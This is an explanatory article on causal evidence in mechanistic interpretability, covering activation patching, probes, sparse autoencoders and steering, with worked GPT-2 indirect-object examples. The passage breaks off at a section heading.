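# Causal Evidence in Mechanistic Interpretability: What Interventions on a Neural Network Can and Cannot Show

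## How a language model computes, and what it means to intervene on it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the parts inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers design the training process, but they do not choose the procedure the trained network follows, and nobody can work out that procedure simply by looking at the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts mechanistic interpretability with behavioural evaluation, in which a tester looks only at the network's inputs and outputs on a finite set of cases.

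The strongest claims in mechanistic interpretability are causal. For example, a researcher who reports that a certain group of components makes a model refuse dangerous requests is claiming that the refusals would change if those components worked differently. The main evidence for such claims comes from interventions, in which the researcher sets some number inside the network to a chosen value during a run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and observes how the output changes, if at all. Researchers disagree about how much these experiments establish, and the answer depends on details of how the models compute.

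### From prompt to next token

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible mistake is "John". OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it is tiny by present standards.

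The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the text. From then on every token position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and each layer takes input from it and adds a result back. At any depth the stream is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

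stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel (twelve in each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers). At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each candidate position. It then adds to the stream a blend of information from those positions, in proportion to the weights. Separate matrices determine what the head copies, so where it takes information from is distinct from what it takes, as Elhage and colleagues emphasise. In the Mary and John prompt, the last token is "to", and its starting vector contains nothing about either name, so the model can answer only if some head brings that information forward.

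MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position. An MLP layer multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how heads and MLP layers divide the work. After a head has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one position, an MLP layer can combine the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

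After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for "Mary" is 16.0 and the logit for "John" is 13.0, a logit difference of 3.0. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so the difference fixes their ratio. The model gives "Mary" about twenty times (e³) the probability of "John", whatever the other tokens score. If some part of the network makes names in general more likely by raising both logits by 1.5, the difference stays at 3.0. The logit difference therefore lets an experimenter study how the model picks the right name, separately from how it comes to expect a name at all. Wang and colleagues measured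 a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but it gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%, because much of the rest went to other continuations.

### Activations, features and circuits

An activation is the set of numbers that a network computes at one place for one input, such as the output of a particular head at the token "to". A component is a part of the network that an experimenter can change separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron.

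A network's components are set by its architecture and need not match concepts a person would recognise. Single neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than a space has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and note that neurons can respond to mixed concepts without superposition. The residual stream offers even less guidance than neurons do, because its individual coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, by rotating every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour.

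Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or subspaces of activations that they propose carry a concept. Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if changing it affects behaviour related to the concept. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, calls any subspace a feature and leaves it to experiments to show whether the subspace means anything. The looser definition is safer when the evidence itself is in question, because it does not assume what the experiment should show.

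A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small separate model that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, which it also learns. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary items to give a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

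‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error. The other penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term depends on what the model later does with the activation. As an invented example, an SAE might rewrite a vector of 1,000 numbers as a sum of 40 items from a dictionary of 8,000. Researchers then name an item by looking at the texts on which it is active.

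A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one with 26 attention heads for the Mary and John task. A circuit's nodes can also be features, and any doubts about those features then apply to the circuit too.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, sorted causal questions into levels that require increasingly strong evidence. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

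| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model |
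| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | For this run, the change would have caused refusal | The same holds for other prompts |

Here y is the outcome (1 if the model refuses, 0 if it complies) and h is the activation at some layer. The two are associated when p(y | h) differs from p(y), so knowing h improves a guess about y. They can be associated even if h has no effect on y, because earlier layers may encode some other concept, perhaps the topic of the request, that affects both h and the refusal.

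An interventional question is about a different quantity:

p(y | do(h := h′))

This is the probability of refusal when an experimenter sets h to the value h′ and lets everything after that point run as usual. The "do" indicates that h was set rather than merely observed. To estimate p(y | h = h′), a researcher collects the prompts on which h happened to equal h′, and those prompts will differ from the rest in many other ways. To estimate the version with "do", the researcher takes the same prompts as before and overwrites h with h′, which cuts the link between h and whatever normally determines it. In the Mary and John example, the experimenter might overwrite the output of one head at the token "to" and see the logit difference fall from 3.0 to 1.2 (invented numbers again), an effect of −1.8 on that prompt.

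At the counterfactual level, the question concerns a single case. Given a prompt x₀ on which the model complied with a harmful request, a researcher looks for an h′ such that setting h to h′, with everything else unchanged, produces a refusal. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and say that they require a model specifying what stays fixed. This seems too strict for the narrowest version of the question, because a network's run is repeatable, so anyone can feed in x₀ again with h set to one exact vector and see the result. A question that mentions a concept, such as "would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?", is harder to answer because a rerun cannot establish which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

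### Estimands and identification

The level is the kind of question a study addresses, and the estimand is the exact quantity that would answer it. The question "Does this head matter?" has no estimand until it is made precise, for example as "By how much does the mean logit difference over these prompts change when the head's output at the last token is replaced with its output from a prompt with three other names?" Two studies of the same head can disagree because their estimands differ. A classifier that reads a concept off an activation measures a different quantity from an experiment that changes the activation.

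Even a well-defined estimand may not be identifiable, meaning that the available evidence may leave more than one possible value for it. For example, a correlation between h and refusal does not identify the effect of h, because the same correlation could arise whether h affects refusal or a common cause drives both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to whole explanations, and defines an explanation as identifiable when it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. SAEs have a similar problem because several different sparse dictionaries can achieve similar values of the training objective, so the objective cannot determine which of them, if any, matches the units that the model uses.

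Researchers bridge the distance between evidence and claim with identification assumptions, conditions that must hold for a measured effect to support the causal claim drawn from it. In a drug trial, one such assumption is that treating one patient does not affect another patient's outcome. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a preprint that urges interpretability researchers to disclose their assumptions as econometricians do, list three for activation patching, the technique of copying an activation from one run into another:

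- the components that the experimenter changes account for all the causal pathways;
- the change does not switch on parallel pathways that are normally dormant;
- the chosen score reflects the property of interest.

How many of these assumptions researchers need depends on what they claim. They need the assumption about all pathways to claim that a set of heads is how the model finds the indirect object, but not to claim only that overwriting a head lowered the logit difference on certain prompts. Lin and Liu write that "validation is not identification," meaning that a good score measures what changed under intervention, but the reason to think that change singles out one mechanism has to come from elsewhere.

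### Full control without a unique answer

An experimenter with access to a network's weights can inspect every activation, set any of them to any value, and repeat the same run as often as they like. Researchers in medicine and economics lack this control. In medicine, nobody can set a patient's blood pressure to an exact value without affecting the rest of the body, or both treat and not treat the same person on the same day. Economists cannot rerun a recession with a different interest rate. One might expect that enough experiments on a network would reveal its mechanism.

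Méloux and colleagues tested that expectation on a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They enumerated every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 such mappings in total.

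The raw counts somewhat overstate the problem, since two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. The result with the two algorithms does not have that weakness, because the algorithms describe different computations and the network passed the test for both. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, so networks that perform more tasks may allow fewer competing explanations. All of these results come from toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

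Measuring the effect of an intervention on a language model does not by itself identify a mechanism, because no one can enumerate the alternatives. Researchers have to justify which unit they changed, what value they set it to, and how they infer a mechanism from the effect.

The simplest way to remove a head's contribution is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may depend on the head's average output as a constant. In practice, zeroing also gave them noisy results. They instead used the head's average output over prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary Mary and John prompts would still carry the information that one name occurs twice. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses values from a run on a second, matched prompt,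 so that the component only takes values it would actually produce. The choice of second prompt strongly affects what the experiment measures. If it replaces a name with a random one, then according to Mueller and colleagues the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

An experimenter can overwrite a whole layer, a head, a neuron, a direction or an SAE dictionary item. Overwriting a head also changes anything it carries besides the information being studied. Overwriting a single direction avoids some of these side effects, but only if it is the right direction, and the residual stream has no preferred axes to help identify it. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusal, but warn that it may be only part of the structure the model uses to represent refusal,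 or one of several such structures.

Joshi and colleagues observe that a successful patching experiment shows that changing some set of components is enough to shift the output on average. It does not show whether the behaviour needs those components or whether others would have worked equally well. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads that take over this job only when the experimenter removes the regular ones. Removing the regular heads therefore reduces the model's performance less than their normal contribution would suggest, and the heads that produce the answer during the experiment partly differ from those that produce it without intervention.

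## Correlational evidence: probes and feature descriptions

Before intervening on a network, a researcher has to decide which of its many activations to change. Correlational studies can help with that choice, and they take less work than interventions. The researcher runs the model without changing its activations and looks for ones that correlate with a concept.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off activations. To build one, a researcher collects texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, runs the model on each, and records the activation h at one layer, often at the last token. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score

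s = w · h + b

and predicts "true" when s is above zero. Training adjusts w and b on some of the texts while the language model stays fixed, and the researcher measures accuracy on the rest. Another common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a two-author preprint, obtained AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for truthfulness and for sentiment in three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

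A score like that shows that the property is decodable, meaning that the activation contains enough information to recover it. Later layers may not use that information, as a small invented example illustrates.

Suppose an early layer computes c, which is 1 if a request concerns weapons and 0 if it does not. The layer writes c into two directions of the residual stream, so later activations contain u = c and v = c. A later layer reads only u and computes a refusal score of 4u − 2. The model refuses when the score is positive. Half of the prompts concern weapons, so the model refuses half the time.

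A probe on v predicts refusal perfectly, since p(refuse | v = 1) is 1. Now an experimenter overwrites v with 0 on a weapons prompt. The refusal score is still 4 × 1 − 2 = 2, and the model refuses as before. Overwriting v with 1 on a harmless prompt leaves the score at −2, and the model complies. In the notation of the previous section,

p(refuse | do(v := 0)) = p(refuse | do(v := 1)) = ½

The probe succeeds and the intervention does nothing, because c causes both v and the refusal.

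Testing the probe on harder inputs would not reveal this. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe is accurate on new inputs like its training inputs. It is strongly decodable if the probe stays accurate, without retraining, after someone changes the input factors that the property depends on. This second test is useful because it catches probes that rely on something that only happened to accompany the property in the training data. The probe on v would still pass, though, because changing the topic changes c and therefore v.

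Real networks show mismatches between decodability and causal effect in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the positions that cover the objects, but patching those positions had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions changed the answer, although the count was only weakly decodable there. This may be because each position still held local information that the model had not yet added up. A low probe score is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a component has no causal role.

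### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. Given enough examples, a flexible classifier can learn almost any labelling of inputs that it can tell apart. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using representations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

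A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer raised accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and made the result much harder to interpret. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer to 10 neurons, accuracy on the real tags barely changed and selectivity rose to 16.6. Selectivity also complicated a comparison between ELMo's layers. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

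Later researchers agreed that probes need controls but disputed this one. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), noted that a control task gives "love" a single tag, although in English it can be a noun or a verb, so the control rewards memorisation and looks little like language. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), proposed measuring how much information it takes to transmit the labels and the probe together, which directly penalises a complicated probe. The control also conflicted with other tests in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a probe built from prompts scored 74.48% on random tags. That score made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

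Researchers still use the basic idea, but more carefully, with controls designed around the shortcut available in each task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position in the reasoning alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Such a margin is good evidence that the activations carry the information, but the probe on v in the example above would also achieve one.

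### Removing the property

One can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and observing the effect. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activations to remove the probe's directions, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label, then used BERT to predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

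Removing coarse part-of-speech information from the last layer cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Removing the markers for where phrases begin barely changed accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after), even though a probe could read those markers with 85% accuracy (always guessing the more common label gives 59%). Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removal hurt word prediction (p = 0.871), although with six data points only a very strong correlation would have been detectable.

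Removing grammatical dependency labels had the largest reported effect, cutting accuracy to 7.1%, but this result is the least informative because it required removing 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12.3%. The phrase-marker result applies only to the last layer. Removing the markers for phrase beginnings from some middle layers slightly lowered BERT's accuracy when it had to fill in a hidden word, so BERT may use this information earlier on.

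These experiments assume that the removal takes out all of the property and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both. They used BERT on sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The intervention targets the number (singular or plural) of the subject and should leave the number of the other noun alone. Separate "validation" probes, trained on different data, read both properties before and after. Completeness is

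C = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where P̂ is the validation probe's distribution over the values of the target property after the intervention, P* is the distribution it should give, and δ is the total variation distance between them. If the goal is to swap singular for plural, P* puts all its probability on plural. If the goal is removal, P* is uniform, and a scaling factor keeps the score between 0 and 1. Selectivity S here means how little the validation probe's reading of the *other* property changes, which has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's score of the same name. Reliability is the harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. These are the best results for four methods in BERT's last layer:

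| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear) | Swap the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear) | Swap the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (linear) | Remove the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear) | Remove the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Amnesic probing uses INLP. When a property has two possible values, a completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still assigned one of them an average probability of about 83% after the removal. Applying any of the methods more strongly eventually reduced its selectivity, and no method was reliable in every layer.

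Part of the low score for removal may come from the measurement. Canby and colleagues note that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the validation probes were not trained on anything like the activations that removal produces. Still, the low score casts more doubt on amnesic probing when removing a property changes nothing, because the property may have survived. If removal does damage, the concern is instead that it disrupted something besides the property. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the three measures to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reports perfect completeness for a new method, in tests run by the method's inventors.

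### How often probing and steering disagree

Steering is a more direct check, in which the researcher adds a direction to the activations and measures how far the output moves towards the concept. Many steering methods reuse a probe's direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best one for steering the output towards it.

There is a statistical reason to doubt it. Imagine an activation with two numbers, h₁ = concept + noise and h₂ = the same noise. The ideal probe computes h₁ − h₂, which cancels the noise. Between examples with and without the concept, however, only the average of h₁ differs. Adding the probe's direction to the activation also pushes h₂ down, which has nothing to do with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions between these extremes:

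w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations, Σ describes how activations vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for this variation, as a good probe does, and a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ. For a fair comparison, they set each direction's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

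They repeated the test at ten depths in three models for two concepts. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were at least as far along the path to Δμ as the best probing directions. A tie would have counted, and the 60 cases share three models, so the count overstates the evidence somewhat. The gap in steering strength between the best probe and Δμ also depends on the concept. At the main layer, the best probe for truthfulness steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as Δμ, while the best probe for sentiment steered about as well as Δμ.

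In other studies, the gap between detecting a property and changing the model's behaviour is larger. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on a Qwen model distinguished hazardous medical cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the best steering method corrected only 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed and disrupted 4 of 65 correct detections. Another medical study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), found no correlation across cases between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering (r = −0.002). *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the one that controls it is not enough to predict whether the behaviour can be steered.

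Some correlational measures are better at predicting the effects of interventions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applies the model's own final readout to an intermediate activation instead of training a new probe. The more visible a concept was by this measure, the better steering tended to work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models in controlled tests. This makes sense because a direction that the readout can detect can already affect the output. Steering had no effect for concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the output.

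### Describing SAE features

The same problem affects the labels that researchers give to SAE dictionary items. Usually a language model writes the label after reading the texts on which the item is most active. Researchers then score the label by how accurately a second model can use it to predict whether the item will be active on new texts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, regard a label based only on selected active examples as weak evidence. They want labels tested on near misses too, because a vague label can fit several unrelated items. They also warn that a concept may be present even when its item is inactive, because a more specialised item may represent it instead.

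Even a perfect score concerns only half of the item. It shows that the description predicts when the item is active, but any effect on the output depends on what later layers do with the item's direction, which plays no part in the scoring. Two items could be active on exactly the same legal documents, one with a direction that makes legal vocabulary more likely and the other with a direction that later layers ignore, and the same description would score equally well for both. Joshi and colleagues accordingly class such descriptions as evidence of association. Some researchers now write output-oriented descriptions, which predict what an item contributes to the generated text, and those need a test on the output. (High scores for descriptions of SAEs on random networks, and doubts about whether SAE items are the model's own units, come up in later sections.)

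In the Qwen study of medical hazards, 3,695 SAE features were statistically significantly associated with hazardous cases, but steering with SAE features corrected none of the model's errors. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely each aligned with a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 100 of the two lists shared 12 features, well above the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority. Their paper, *Decodability is Not Causality*, is a small-team preprint that covers only this one 2024 model.

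The researchers then ablated groups of items. Removing items that appeared on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing items that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random items flipped 1%. On held-out data, the gap between shared and probe-only items was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Part of the gap also comes from the selection method, because the researchers chose the shared items for their estimated influence on the same output.

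### Where correlation is enough

Probes and descriptions are good at suggesting where to intervene, but how good varies from case to case. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech models, the layer with the best probe for speaker age in one model was next to the layer where steering helped most. For sex or gender in another model, the corresponding layers were 9 and 23, and probe accuracy was unrelated to the benefit of steering.

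A probe used for monitoring only needs to predict the outcome of interest. It can flag answers that are likely to be wrong whether the activation it reads causes the errors or only shares a cause with them, provided the correlation holds on the inputs the system will receive. The probe on v would work well as a refusal monitor until someone changed how the model writes v.

Sadeghi and Becker tried something similar on factual questions. Steering a model towards "I don't know" on every question also made it abstain on some questions it would have answered correctly. When they steered only the questions that a probe had flagged, this loss of correct answers fell from 7 percentage points to 2 in Llama and from 3 to 0.8 in Qwen, and the models kept 65% and 84% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors. The probe met the standard they had set in advance only in Qwen. A much simpler flag, based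 on how uncertain the model was about the first word of its answer, met the same standard in Llama but not in Qwen, so these results don't establish that a monitor that reads activations is better than one that reads only the output.

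## Interventions on one part of a model: ablation and patching

Researchers intervene on a model to test whether it uses an activation, which a probe cannot show. The most common intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

### One experiment, step by step

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The experimenter pairs it with a counterfactual input, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "John". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, although there is nothing wrong with the second. The score on both prompts is the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". With invented numbers, the experiment goes like this:

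1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every attention head. The logit difference is 3.0.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −3.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output at the last token, "to", with the output saved from the clean run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream. The logit difference is now −1.2.

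Copying one activation moved the logit difference by 1.8. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express such an effect as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted) = (−1.2 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.3

A score of 0 means that the copy changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. The experimenter repeats step 3 for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and ranks them by score, or copies several heads at once. Wang and colleagues had found that a group called the S-Inhibition heads steers the model away from the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda restored these heads, the score was 1.04.

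A patching score reflects only the differences between the two prompts. Both prompts mention a store and a drink, so a head that carries only those facts has the same output in both runs, and copying that output has no effect. In the pair above, the correct name changes from Mary to John, and its place in the opening list changes from first to second. A head that carries only "the answer is the first name" could therefore get a high score. If the corrupted prompt were "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the answer would still be the first name, and patching that head would have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise researchers to list what their prompts change and to try several kinds of corrupted prompt.

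### What to put in place of the activation

Patching from a matched prompt is one of several ways to replace an activation, and each answers a different question.

| Replacement | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Sets the activation to zero | What changes if this component adds nothing? |
| Mean | Uses the average over a set of prompts | What does the model lose without the information that varies across those prompts? |
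| Noise | Adds random noise to the key words' starting vectors, then restores one activation | Which activations bring back the answer when the key words are garbled? |
| Counterfactual value | Copies the activation from a matched prompt | Which activations carry the difference between these two prompts? |
| Optimal ablation | Picks the value that distorts the model least | How much does the model lose even with the most favourable substitute? |

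Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that zero is a natural replacement value only for units that are normally at zero, such as SAE features. An average is less arbitrary, but it may be a value that no input produces. It also may not represent a meaning between those of the vectors averaged. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, note that averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give the vector for "mediocre", and they use averages only to remove information.

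Noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt, but the results depend heavily on how much the experimenter adds. If the experimenter adds slightly too little, the model can still recover the right answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes optimal ablation as a way to minimise distortion. It helps distinguish the loss of a component's information from the harm done by an unsuitable replacement.

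Heimersheim and Nanda, like Zhang and Nanda, prefer counterfactual values, partly because the experimenter can choose what varies, but the result is narrower. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss any component that establishes that the answer should be a country.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

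The experiment above copied a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether this restored the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. In noising, the experimenter copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether this disrupts the answer. Neither method needs to involve random noise, and the two can give opposite results for the same component.

Suppose that the model answers correctly only when component C is on, and that C depends on components A and B. In the clean run A and B are both on (1), and in the corrupted run both are off (0). The experimenter patches A alone:

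| How C depends on A and B | Denoising: A = 1, B = 0 | Noising: A = 0, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C = 0, the answer stays wrong | C = 0, the answer breaks |
| C = A OR B | C = 1, the answer returns | C = 1, the answer stays right |

With an AND gate, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour because B is still off, so denoising finds only C. With an OR gate, corrupting A alone does not break the behaviour because B is still on, so noising finds only C. Denoising tests whether an activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour while everything else is corrupted, and noising tests whether it is *necessary* while everything else is clean. Transformers contain both kinds of structure. A head that depends on an earlier head's output behaves like part of an AND gate, and a head with a backup behaves like part of an OR gate.

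Sufficiency is a limited finding, because a late component that restores an answer may only be passing on what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its saved value from the clean run already includes the effect of the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not, even though the head is just as much a part of the mechanism.

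### How the corruption and the metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda used denoising to test how much the choice of method affects which parts of a model look important. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they corrupted the second "John" either by swapping in the other name or by adding noise to its starting vector. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. They detected different sets of heads with the two corruptions, whichever metric they used.

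Noise also made one head, 0.10 (layer 0, head 10), look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by signalling that a name occurs twice. The attention weights suggest that this happened because the noise disturbed the mechanism as well as removing the information. On clean prompts, the name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, gave the right name an average weight of 0.58. After a swap they behaved normally, with the two names exchanging roles. After noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads after noise recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference instead of 1.04.

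The results also depend on which words the experimenter corrupts. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three name mover heads, while corrupting "Mary" and the first "John" revealed all three under almost every combination of method and metric. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", adding noise produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger model. This peak was two to five times as high as the one produced by swapping landmarks. Causal tracing, an influential line of work on where models store facts, had focused on those layers.

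The choice of metric can hide components too. Two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, push the model towards the wrong name. Restoring such a head in the corrupted run should lower the probability of "Mary", but after the swap that probability is only 0.03, so it cannot fall by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected because the threshold was 0.027. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer dropped to 0.0005, so neither head could be detected. They detected both heads in both experiments when they used the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

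The logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted model gives the wrong name a much higher logit than the right one, and a patch that simply damages the model can shrink that gap and look like a recovery. In the worked example, a patch that made the two logits equal would move the logit difference from −3.0 to 0 and score 0.5, even if it carried no information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but they recommend computing several metrics and checking the logit of each answer separately. They advise against accuracy for exploratory work because it ignores every change too small to flip the answer and attributes the whole effect to whichever component happens to flip it.

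### When other components make up for the loss

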